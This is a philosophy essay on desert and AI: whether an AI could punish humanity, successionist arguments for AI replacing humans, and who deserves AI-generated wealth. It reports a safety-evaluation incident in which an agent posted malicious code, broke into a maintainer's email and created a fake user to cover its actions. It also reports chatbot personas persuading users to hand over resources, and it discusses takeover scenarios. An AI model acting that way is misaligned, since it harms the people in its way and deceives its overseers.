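A stronger version of the second argument relies on consistency instead of predictions about AI. Many people think it is acceptable to kill pigs for food because pigs are less intelligent than people. If that is a good reason, a being far more intelligent than people could have an equally good reason to kill people. Those who accept the first killing but object to the second seem to want a rule that always favours their own side.

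One possible answer is that greater intelligence alone does not entitle a being to use less intelligent ones. Someone might argue that any being able to plan its life and understand right and wrong has full moral rights, even if other beings are more intelligent. Humans meet this standard and pigs do not, so an AI would not be justified in treating humans as humans treat pigs. Critics will reply that human babies don't meet the standard either.

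If factory farming is wrong, it is wrong because strength and intelligence do not entitle anyone to make weaker beings suffer. The same principle forbids an AI to make humans suffer, so someone who accuses humanity of seriously wronging animals can't consistently accept an AI doing the same to humans. The right conclusion is that people should treat animals better.

### Losing the right to complain

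The consistency argument may still seem incomplete, because a lifelong supporter of factory farming would sound absurd complaining about what the AI did, even if the AI was acting wrongly. Philosophers discuss this as a question of standing, which is the position someone must be in to properly blame another person.

In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to silence a critic without denying that the criticism is true. One is to point out that the critic has done something similar or worse. The other is to point out that the critic helped bring about what they are condemning. Cohen's main example was an Israeli ambassador who condemned Palestinian terrorism. He argued that Israel's conduct left the ambassador badly placed to condemn it, but he did not conclude that the terrorism was justified.

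In an AI disaster, "Look who's talking" could apply to the supporter of factory farming, and the second reply could apply to a chief executive who had built the AI. Neither reply makes the disaster right. If someone steals a habitual bicycle thief's own bicycle, his friends may laugh when he complains, but the theft is still a crime and the police should look for whoever did it.

R. Jay Wallace argued in a 2010 paper, "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons", that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct too. Hypocrites instead expose others to blame while shielding themselves, as if their own interests mattered more, and this violates the idea that everyone has equal standing. If Wallace is right, the fault lies in how hypocrites blame, so they can correct it. Someone who admits that factory farming is wrong and stops paying for it is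 in a better position to object to what an AI does.

Standing also belongs to individuals. Babies have never harmed an animal, and many Hindus and Buddhists have avoided meat all their lives. They could complain about an AI that mistreated them, or complain on their neighbours' behalf. People don't need standing to defend themselves, either. If a robber attacks the owner of a cruel chicken farm, the owner may fight back even if he has no standing to condemn the robber's violence.

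### Whether an AI could punish humanity

Even if some people deserved to suffer for building AI or for mistreating animals, an AI that harmed them might not be punishing them.

In 1959 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the standard case of punishment as something unpleasant that a person with authority deliberately imposes on a supposed offender for an offence. Feinberg added that punishment expresses condemnation, which distinguishes a fine from a parking fee. An AI that killed people to use their land for solar panels would not be punishing them, because it would have no authority to punish, would not be responding to an offence and would not be expressing condemnation.

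The harm that worries most researchers is of this kind. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts an incident that Christiano described in his lectures, from a safety evaluation of a Claude agent. While working on a difficult task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the person's email. Christiano said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle". It would have treated anyone in that person's position the same way, whatever their character.

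A harm that isn't punishment might still give guilty people what they deserve. On Kagan's view, the world might be better in one respect if lightning struck an unpunished murderer. But an AI disaster would be much more like lightning hitting a crowded cinema with one murderer in the audience. That would not be an improvement, because a harm that takes no account of guilt matches what people deserve only by chance.

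The punishment would also be badly out of proportion to the wrongdoing. Legal systems punish reckless people according to how much danger they caused and how much they knew, and dangerous drivers usually go to prison for a few years at most. In a disaster that killed everyone, the chief executive, the safety engineer, the student with the chatbot and her baby brother would all get the same punishment. Even someone who thought the chief executive deserved to die would have to admit that death was far too harsh for the other three.

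An AI that did care about guilt would avoid some of these problems. If Van Belle is right that a more discerning AI would judge individuals separately, it would have no reason to sentence humanity as a whole. It might prosecute a few hundred people and leave the rest alone. It would still need the authority to punish them, because guilt alone doesn't provide it, just as a thief's guilt doesn't give a neighbour the right to collect the fine.

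The best case for that authority comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that where there is no government, anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law. An AI could say that it has to try people for what they do to chickens because no human court ever will. But Locke also held that the punishment must be in proportion to the offence, and should aim to repair the damage and prevent more. He thought that people set up governments partly because they are biased when they judge their own cases. No court would let a judge try a defendant whose house the judge stood to inherit, and an AI that took control of the Earth after finding humanity guilty would have a much greater interest in the verdict.

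## Whether a better AI would deserve humanity's place

An AI might take humanity's place without this being a punishment for anything. Successionists think it should do so if it is good or capable enough. Their main argument is that the better being merits the future, as the faster runner merits the medal, whether or not the loser did anything wrong.

### Who wants AI to take over

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him saying that future machines alarm him less than they alarm many people, because he considers them humanity's offspring, "ourselves in more potent form".

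The AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has imagined a takeover in which AI kills everyone, and asked, "is it so bad?" He pointed out that humans had predecessors too, and thought it arrogant to expect the human form to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

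In a New York Times account of an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital beings.

Musk's own view has since become less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. He may have meant only that humans could be proud of what they had started.

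Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes one held in a San Francisco mansion. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended another in New York in September 2025 and reported on it for Vox in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and said AI might carry it much further.

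Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But the people who attended didn't necessarily agree. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

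In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the label hides wider support for replacing humans. Successionists want separate AI systems to take over. Other people in Silicon Valley reject that but hope to become "posthuman" themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Some of them say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because posthumans would regard ordinary humans as useless and in the way.

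Torres is right that someone can reject successionism and still want a future without ordinary humans. But Torres's examples include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written about longer lives and digital minds. As Torres acknowledges, Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. People can want longer lives without wanting posthumans to push humans aside, even if that is what would happen.

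In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) makes a similar charge against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Williams says the movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

### Merit instead of guilt

Guilt plays some part in successionism. Kulveit thinks people can turn collective guilt about animals and the environment into a claim that it is "fair" for a superior successor to replace humans. But the idea of passing the torch to a better successor does not require humans to have done anything wrong.

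In the argument from desert, humanity deserves harm because of its conduct. In the argument from merit, the AI deserves a benefit because of its qualities, and humanity loses out as a result. It is therefore no reply to point out that babies are innocent, since the runner who comes second is innocent too. The argument needs different premises:

1. Some future AI will be better than humans.
2. A better being deserves to have the place of a worse one.
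3. There is not enough room for both.

The conclusion is that humans should give up their place to the AI.

### A vacant post and an occupied house

Suppose a hospital advertises for a surgeon. The best-qualified applicant deserves the job, because the job exists to treat patients and nobody has it yet.

Suppose a stranger asks a woman for her house. He is stronger and cleverer than she is, gives more to charity and would take better care of the garden. His merits give him no claim to the house, because she is entitled to it whether or not she deserves it.

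Humanity's place on Earth is more like the house, because people already live here and nobody has advertised a vacancy.

A successionist could reply that humanity is more like the captain of a ship. If a captain keeps hitting rocks, the ship's owners can appoint a better one, even though the post isn't vacant. This is a good reply about who should hold power, since humans aren't obviously entitled to run the planet just because they do so now. But a captain who is replaced loses only the job, not his life. The comparison might support giving an AI some of humanity's decisions, if someone had the authority to appoint it, but it doesn't support eliminating humanity.

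Moravec's comparison with children has a similar limit. Children usually inherit a house because of a will or the law, not because they are better than their parents, and they have to wait until their parents die. Kulveit points out that most people also want their own children to inherit the future.

It isn't clear that an AI would deserve credit for being better. Engineers would have designed it and trained it on what people had written. If Rawls was right that nobody deserves their natural talents, an AI presumably doesn't deserve its artificial ones. Schmidtz would answer that someone can come to deserve an opportunity by using it well, but an AI that nobody has built yet hasn't done that.

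Other successionists appeal to physics. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Writing under the name Beff Jezos, he argued that the universe favours matter that has adapted to capture more energy and use it up. Even if this is true, it only describes what tends to happen. It doesn't show that an AI would deserve humanity's place because it used more energy, any more than a wildfire deserves the forest it burns.

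Faggella's torch suggests an argument that does not need desert. If AI systems would have much better experiences than humans, replacing humans with them would increase the total happiness in the universe, so someone who cares only about that total should favour it. But by the same reasoning, it would be good to replace any happy family with a slightly happier one. Most people reject this because they think the members of the first family matter for their own sake, not just as containers for happiness.

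### Whether the AI would be conscious

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want to prevent human extinction, so they are not successionists in the usual sense. They rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane's view that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its surroundings. If Earth is the only place with conscious life, everything of value in the universe is here. They think human lives are the most valuable on Earth, so humans matter on a cosmic scale.

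One proposal offers a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus makes human extinction unavoidable. People would build humanoid robots that copied the memories, character and habits of particular humans, much as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* learns to imitate a sick girl in case she dies. Since nobody could build billions of such robots, an algorithm would choose which people and traits to copy.

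The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of humanity's value, because they could behave well and add to knowledge. The robots might even restart life from chemicals, and so eventually bring conscious beings back.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls this an insurance policy and accepts that it may be wise to have one, but doubts that a world without consciousness would be worth much. He thinks few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, aware of nothing, even if they became brilliant at chess or the piano. This is a persuasive argument that such a life would not be good for whoever has it. It is a weaker argument against the hope that the robots would restart life, because the value would then lie in the conscious beings who came later.

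The two sides also disagree about an AI that kills everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that it might count as a "super-successor", since it would incorporate much of what humans had been and done. Erler thinks this is unlikely, because the AI that most worries safety researchers is a powerful tool with no consciousness and a badly specified goal. For example, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible.

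If consciousness is what makes a successor worthy, people need a way to detect it. One proposed test is to ask a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which should make more sense to a being with experiences of its own. Lavazza and Vilaça note that advanced chatbots could easily pass. Chatbots are trained on what humans have written about these ideas, so their answers reveal little about whether they feel anything. People could therefore hand over the world to an AI that passed every test but was not conscious.

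### Whether it would be good

An AI could also be conscious and brilliant but still bad. Soares uses a parable to illustrate that intelligence guarantees little else. In it, an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. Every show is different, so the result is extremely complex, but nobody is there to enjoy it.

An AI might convince people that it was wise and kind without being either. Kulveit gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some of the characters it played persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

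An AI that was morally better than humans would presumably care about the people already living on Earth. If it killed them or drove them out to take their place, that would be a strong reason to think it was not morally better.

A better AI may not need humanity's place. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted energy could take nearly all the rest and leave the planet alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside very different kinds of minds. Torres may be right that more powerful beings would not tolerate humans for long. That would be a good reason not to create them, but it would not give them a right to humanity's place.

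### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Page's accusation raises a separate problem. If it is wrong to favour people because of their race, perhaps it is also wrong to favour them because of their species.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, and he called it "hubristic or merely silly" to think that the universe takes a special interest in them. But he thought the universe has no point of view from which humans could be unimportant. In a line that the philosopher Christopher Grau quotes, Williams wrote that there is "no other point of view except ours" in which human activities can matter or fail to matter.

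If Williams is right, Faggella's "cosmic questions" are questions about what people care about. The fact that someone is human can be a reason to help them, without proof that humans are superior.

Williams tested this with a story about intelligent, benevolent aliens who are much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. The aliens have found that species cause trouble when they insist too much on their own ways, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their culture. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would have to join the aliens on principle. He thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?"

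Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his warning that people who hope to justify humanity's whole hold on the world "before a higher court" will either deceive themselves into thinking they have succeeded or come to hate humanity because they never can.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the word "speciesism", replied that people often ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. A slaveholder in 1860 could have asked the same question of a white neighbour who opposed slavery. Singer thought the right answer was to side with whoever was doing right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity. But if doing so really were the only way to prevent far greater misery and injustice, he thought loyalty to the species should not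 stand in the way.

Singer is right that loyalty alone cannot justify what a group does. But this gives successionists only limited support, because while the slaveholder was defending his power over other people, most people who object to AI replacing them are defending their lives. People can defend their lives without preferring humans, just as the woman can keep her house without thinking she is better than the stranger. Someone with no bias towards humans would still object to killing eight billion people who want to live, and would object in the same way to deleting eight billion conscious AIs.

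Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are prejudiced in favour of humans. They care about minds of every kind, including any that run on computer chips, and they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. They object to building it in a rush, because they expect that such an AI would not share their concern for other minds and would use up resources that other civilisations might have needed. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because people who want a varied universe cannot give absolute power to something that would make it uniform. They may be wrong about the AI's goals, but their objection doesn't depend on a preference for humans.

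### Extinction without the end of all value

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Matthew Barnett makes a narrower claim than most successionists. He does not want AI to replace anyone by force, and he thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone. But he thinks that would be less bad than an asteroid wiping out all complex life, because an AI civilisation might continue and be valuable.

Suppose the lives of everyone now alive are worth 1 unit and the whole future of a human civilisation is worth 1,000.

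| What kills everyone | What comes afterwards | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid | Nothing | 1,001 |
| AI | A civilisation worth 1,000 | 1 |
| AI | A civilisation worth 500 | 501 |
| AI | A civilisation with no conscious beings, worth nothing | 1,001 |

Nobody knows which of the last three rows is closest to the truth. Barnett argues that an AI civilisation could be worth more or less than a human one, so assuming without evidence that it would be worth less is just a bias towards humans. But people know that humans are conscious and do not know whether AI would be, which is a reason to expect an AI civilisation to be worth less. It might make up for this by being much larger or happier.

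Barnett also compares replacement by AI to the way each human generation dies and the next takes over. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most to people now alive, because children don't normally kill their parents.

Barnett concludes that people should be less willing to delay AI, which might cure diseases and slow ageing. If the risk of extinction is below about 15%, he thinks it makes sense for people alive today to want faster progress. But a 15% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would lead to at most 600 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by more than half. His case therefore depends largely on how much safer a delay would make AI.

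Barnett's claim is about how much value would survive, and it doesn't depend on an AI deserving anything. Someone could accept it and still think an AI had no right to take over.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit tries to explain successionism by what makes it attractive. Many people who build AI know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine becoming obsolete and frightening to imagine that everyone might die. Successionism relieves these tensions by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the disaster as progress. Kulveit thinks that ideas that relieve such tensions can spread whether or not they are true.

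His account is plausible, though he offers no survey or experiment to support it. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. He added that someone could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety, who might, for instance, enjoy feeling that they are saving the world.

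Ngo's objection is sound because explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it, whether the belief is in successionism or in collective punishment. Kulveit's account still gives AI developers a reason to check their thinking if they find successionism comforting, just as a judge should take extra care with a case that could benefit a friend.

Kulveit does give some direct counterarguments in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon are good. He allows that a future humanity might choose to hand over to AI, but thinks people could become much wiser first. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 post about successionism, argues that it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession today. Kulveit could agree, since leaving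 the decision to later generations does not rule succession out, whereas an AI takeover in the next few years would make the decision for them.

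## Who deserves the wealth that AI produces

If AI does not destroy or replace humanity, it may make some people extremely rich. In June 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth must benefit humanity. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public statement with more than 1,000 signers, is blunter: "We all made AI possible. We all deserve a share."

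The innocence of babies is no longer an objection, because the group here is supposed to deserve something good. But another objection is that babies did not help make AI.

### Knowledge from earlier generations

A person working today produces far more than an equally hard-working person did in 1800. In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), Alperovitz and Daly attribute this mainly to knowledge left by earlier generations. They think people would receive only 10 to 20% of their income if the market paid them just for their own contribution. They also argue that few inventors were irreplaceable, citing Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for telephone patents on the same day.

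The economist Herbert Simon, also a founder of AI research, had already reached a similar figure. In Boston Review, he compared the richest countries with the poorest and attributed the gap largely to "social capital", meaning mainly stored knowledge, including how to organise and govern. He estimated that social capital produces about 90% of income in rich countries, and he thought the members of a society own it jointly. He said one could argue on moral grounds for a 90% income tax to return the money to "its real owners".

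Simon also considered a lower tax of 70%. A person with an income of $100,000 would keep $30,000, compared with $10,000 under a 90% tax, which would leave roughly what Simon guessed the person had really earned. He calculated that in the United States, half the revenue from the 70% tax would pay for all government programmes, and the other half would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from the book, Daly cites two more economists with similar figures. Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change explained nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. William Baumol estimated that innovation since 1870 contributed nearly 90% of current GDP. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Simon compared countries, Solow explained growth, and Baumol counted innovations, including some by people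 who are still alive.

Simon's comparison shows that living in a rich society makes an enormous difference to what people earn. But if every American stopped working tomorrow and left the libraries standing, income would fall by nearly 100%. Knowledge can't be responsible for 90% of the total and workers for nearly 100% of it. Production needs both, so the comparison doesn't settle who deserves what.

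### The people who wrote the training data

The argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for the telephone, because many of the people whose work went into AI are still alive. Suppose a retired programmer spent fifteen years answering strangers' questions on a forum, and her answers helped AI models learn to write code.

Hurka thinks that the income someone deserves depends on their effort multiplied by their contribution. Someone who works hard at counting blades of grass deserves nothing for it, because it helps nobody. Someone whose skin painlessly gives off a pleasant scent also deserves nothing, because it takes no effort. The programmer both makes an effort and contributes something. A person whose chatter a microphone happened to record is more like the person with the scent, because their contribution took little effort.

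James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, proposed an "AI dividend" for every citizen. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, quotes him as saying that if companies use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks". But royalties go to particular authors, based on how much their work is used. A programmer whose code is widely used would receive far more than a neighbour who never wrote anything online, and a toddler would receive nothing.

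Sanders adds that the companies have "essentially" stolen people's creative work. If so, they should pay the people they stole from, not the public. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies of some 500,000 books. The claim rested on copyright, which is an entitlement, so the payment for a book did not depend on how good it was.

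### Dividing 100 units

Suppose ten people live on an island, where an AI system earns 100 units. An engineer spent 600 hours building it and gave up 10 units of pay elsewhere. An investor spent 100 hours on the project and risked 90 units. Three writers each spent 100 hours on the texts that the engineer used to train it. The other five islanders had nothing to do with it.

Suppose we measure each person's contribution by how much less the system would have earned without them. The engineer's contribution is 54 units, the investor's is 40, and each writer's is 2.

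| Rule | Desert base | Engineer | Investor | Three writers in total | Five others in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hours worked | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Contribution | Earnings lost without that person | 54 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Effort × contribution | Both of these | 87.6 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Risk | What the person chose to stake | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | None | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

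Each writer has a weak claim based on contribution, because the system could manage without any one of them. But without any of the three, the system would have nothing to train on and would earn nothing. As a group, they could claim to be responsible for the whole 100 units. The engineer could make the same claim if nobody else on the island knew how to build the system.

The other five receive something only under equal shares, which ignore what anyone did. They might say they deserve a share simply because they belong to the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of this kind, on which citizens can deserve things such as political rights from their country because they are citizens. But then the islanders would deserve a share of any income, including income from a fishing boat, and the fact that the AI learned from shared knowledge would add nothing to their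 claim.

### Whether everyone deserves what nobody earned

The investor Warren Buffett has said that society is responsible for a very significant part of what he has earned. Daly asks whether society doesn't therefore deserve a very significant share of it. But he also writes that inherited knowledge comes to people "through no effort of our own". If that is why Buffett doesn't deserve the money, then nobody else who inherited the knowledge deserves it either.

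Perhaps society itself, which outlives its members, deserves the wealth that AI produces. This argument could work for a state, which is a group agent. The US government paid for much of the early research behind the internet, so it might deserve some return. Humanity, however, never decided as a group to invest in anything, and most of the people who built up its knowledge are dead.

The argument may therefore show only that nobody deserves most of the wealth. That would still remove one reason for letting the developers keep it all. If two hikers find a gold nugget, neither deserves it, and splitting it equally seems sensible. If one of them can't afford to eat, her need is a reason to give her more. If the law gives the nugget to whoever picks it up first, that person is entitled to it, though we can still ask whether the law is a good one.

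The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks something similar is true of income in general. According to the encyclopedia, he argues that claims to deserve economic benefits for things like effort or talent either fail or are really claims about some other kind of justice. Just rules may entitle a surgeon to more income than a porter, but on his view something other than desert has to justify the rules.

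People harmed by AI may have a better claim based on desert. A translator who loses her livelihood to a chatbot could deserve compensation without having achieved anything, like the customers with food poisoning. But the restaurant was negligent, and a company that offers a cheaper service doesn't normally owe anything to its competitors' staff. Her claim would be stronger if the company had copied her translations without permission.

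### What the developers can say

AI developers can reply that the inheritance was open to everyone. Many people could read the same research papers, but few worked eighty-hour weeks or risked their savings to turn them into a product. The developers also did not use the knowledge up. Sanders compares it to the oil that made Norway rich, but a chemistry textbook, unlike a barrel of oil, is still there for others after someone has used it.

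Hurka gives them some support. If someone's decision to use a talent determines whether other people benefit, he thinks it is appropriate to reward the whole contribution, even though luck supplied the talent. The same could be true of someone who decides to use inherited knowledge.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered a different defence of large fortunes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a million basketball fans each paying 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If everyone started with a fair share and the fans paid freely, Nozick saw no injustice in the result. Similarly, a company can grow rich because millions of people freely pay for its chatbot. On this defence, Chamberlain and the company can be entitled to the money without deserving it, like the vicious grandchild who inherits a fortune.

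However, Nozick also required people to acquire things justly, and he thought past injustices should be corrected. A company that trained its models on pirated books would not meet his standard. The fans also risked only their own money, whereas AI customers may help fund something that endangers people who never agreed to it.

The developers' claim to have contributed a great deal also conflicts with a common excuse for building dangerous AI, that someone else would build it anyway. Hurka measures a person's contribution by comparing what happens with what would have happened if that person had not worked and others had adjusted. By this measure, if a rival would have built the same system six months later, the company contributed only six months' earlier access to it.

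Risk is also a weak basis for claiming that investors deserve the wealth AI produces. Investors who might lose everything can reasonably ask for a high return, but a lottery winner took a risk too, and few people would say that she deserved the jackpot.

An engineer can deserve good pay for hard and useful work, but it is much harder to show that anyone deserves $100 billion. Someone with that much may be legally entitled to it, but a legislature can still tax large fortunes more heavily without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

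### Proposals to share the gains

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a substantial share of the world's economic output. The promise would cost little, because no company could be sure of earning that much. The proposal aimed to benefit humanity, whether or not humanity deserved it.

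By 2026 politicians were discussing public ownership. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a bill from 18 June that would take half the stock of the biggest American AI companies in a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. A 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports strong survey support for a transfer of this size.

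Sanders appeals to the knowledge of all humanity, but the bill would pay only people in the United States. Dividing the same $350 billion among eight billion people would give each about $44. If the payment is a return on humanity's knowledge, a Kenyan has as good a claim to it as a Texan. Simon faced the same problem because he based his estimate on a comparison of rich and poor countries, but he set aside the question of justice between them.

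President Trump also liked the idea of making the public partners in AI companies, saying, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Vice President Vance preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, opposed state ownership. He warned that it could lead to a social credit system that watches everyone, according to 鲍's Chinese report, *美国版“AI全民红利”*. The same report mentions a South Korean official's idea of a "citizen dividend" from AI profits.

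Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund to give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". In July, Abdullahi (2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. OpenAI presents its ideas as a way to share prosperity, not as payment of a debt.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties help to the unemployment rate. At 10%, its priority would be more generous unemployment insurance. If AI caused unprecedented unemployment, governments would need new taxes and new ways of sharing the revenue, such as a basic income. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" to pay for this. These proposals rest on need, so they would apply even if the unemployed had contributed nothing to AI.

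Of these proposals, only the AI Pledge says outright that everyone deserves a share. Talarico's royalties and Sanders's charge of theft are closer to claims of ownership. Alaska, one of Sanders's own examples, shows that a dividend does not need to be based on desert or ownership. Though none of its residents made the oil, the state has paid them a yearly dividend from its oil wealth for decades.

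### A life of unearned plenty

Suppose the wealth from AI is shared so well that nobody needs a job. A woman born in 2060 has a comfortable home, good health care and plenty of free time, and she never does paid work. It may seem that she doesn't deserve any of it.

Hurka holds that effort and contribution make people deserve income, while virtue makes them deserve happiness. Someone who is kind to her friends and looks after her father may deserve a happy life even if she has never earned any money.

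Hurka also thinks desert of income is purely comparative. An hour's work earns much more in an advanced economy than in a poor one, but he thinks workers in both get what they deserve as long as incomes within each economy are proportional to effort and contribution. We live far better than people who worked just as hard in 1800, and few of us feel guilty about it. If nobody works in 2060, nobody will have earned more than anyone else, which is a reason to give everyone the same income.

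Kagan would count it as a defect if she received more than she deserved. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that for people who deserve to do well, getting too much is better than getting too little by the same amount. On the simpler fit formula, welfare beyond what she deserves makes the world neither better nor worse. It is hard to believe that her extra comfort does no good, which is a reason not to judge her life by desert alone.

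Not deserving something good is also different from deserving to go without it. A child born in a peaceful country did nothing to deserve peace, but that is no reason to start a war. The woman might still miss the satisfaction of building something difficult, and that would be a real loss, though she could build a boat or learn the cello without being paid. Her comfort would be much harder to defend if people in other countries had no share of the wealth and were going hungry.

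## Whether a group must accept an outcome it did not choose

Most people will have little say in what AI does to the world, whether it makes them rich or ruins them. According to the last premise of the argument from desert, they must accept the outcome anyway, because people must accept what they deserve, even from an AI. But "accept" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

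### Four ways to accept a sentence

Suppose a court justly sentences a burglar to five years in prison. Someone who says he must accept this could mean any of four things:

- He must bear the cost, by serving the five years.
- He must not resist, for example by escaping or fighting the guards.
- He must not complain.
- He must endorse the sentence, which means agreeing that it is right.

A person can do some of these without the others. The burglar might serve all five years while trying to climb the wall every month. He might never try to escape but write to a newspaper every week about how harsh the judge was. He might say nothing, because complaining would cost him his job in the prison library, and still think the judge was wrong. Or he might think the sentence was right and run away anyway when his daughter falls ill.

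The same is true of groups. Miller thinks the outvoted employees of a polluting firm must help pay to clean up the river, but they can still say the vote was a mistake. And someone who lacks standing to complain about a harm may still be free to resist it.

The argument from desert works only if the group has at least a duty not to resist. People who suffer a harm only because an AI has overpowered them have not accepted it in any relevant sense.

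The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defended almost unlimited government in *Leviathan* (1651), but he thought that even a justly condemned man has no duty to accept his punishment. Hobbes argued that people escape a violent life without government by agreeing to obey a sovereign, a ruler or assembly whose every act they authorise in advance. But in chapter 14 he starts from each person's natural liberty to use their own power to stay alive, and he argues that a promise not to defend one's own body is void. He points out that armed guards take criminals to prison and to execution, which shows that nobody relies on such promises.

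Chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, applies this to punishment. If the sovereign orders a justly condemned man to kill himself, to go without food or medicine, or not to resist his attackers, the man may disobey. He commits no injustice by resisting execution, even though the sovereign may justly execute him. Hobbes says the same about groups. If many people have committed a capital crime together and all expect to die for it, they may join forces to defend their lives, "which the guilty man may as well do as the innocent". They lose this excuse only if the sovereign offers them a pardon.

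Hobbes held that no one may resist the sovereign to save another person, because a government could not protect anyone if bystanders could obstruct it. Similarly, under German law today, a prisoner who simply escapes commits no crime, but someone who helps him does.

Hobbes's view is less convincing about harms short of death. A burglar who breaks a guard's arm to avoid five years in prison seems to do something wrong. But the harm in the argument from desert could be everyone's death, where Hobbes's view is most convincing.

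Socrates accepted a death sentence he did not think he deserved. An Athenian jury condemned him in 399 BCE for impiety and corrupting the young. In Plato's *Crito*, his friend Crito visits him in prison and tells him that a little money will get him out and that friends in Thessaly will take him in. Socrates refuses because he thinks it is always wrong to injure anyone, even in return for an injury. He thinks escaping would injure Athens, since no city can survive if individuals set its verdicts aside.

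Socrates then imagines the laws of Athens arguing with him. They say that they gave him his birth and education, that he agreed to obey them by staying in the city for seventy years, and that every citizen may either persuade the laws that they are wrong or obey them.

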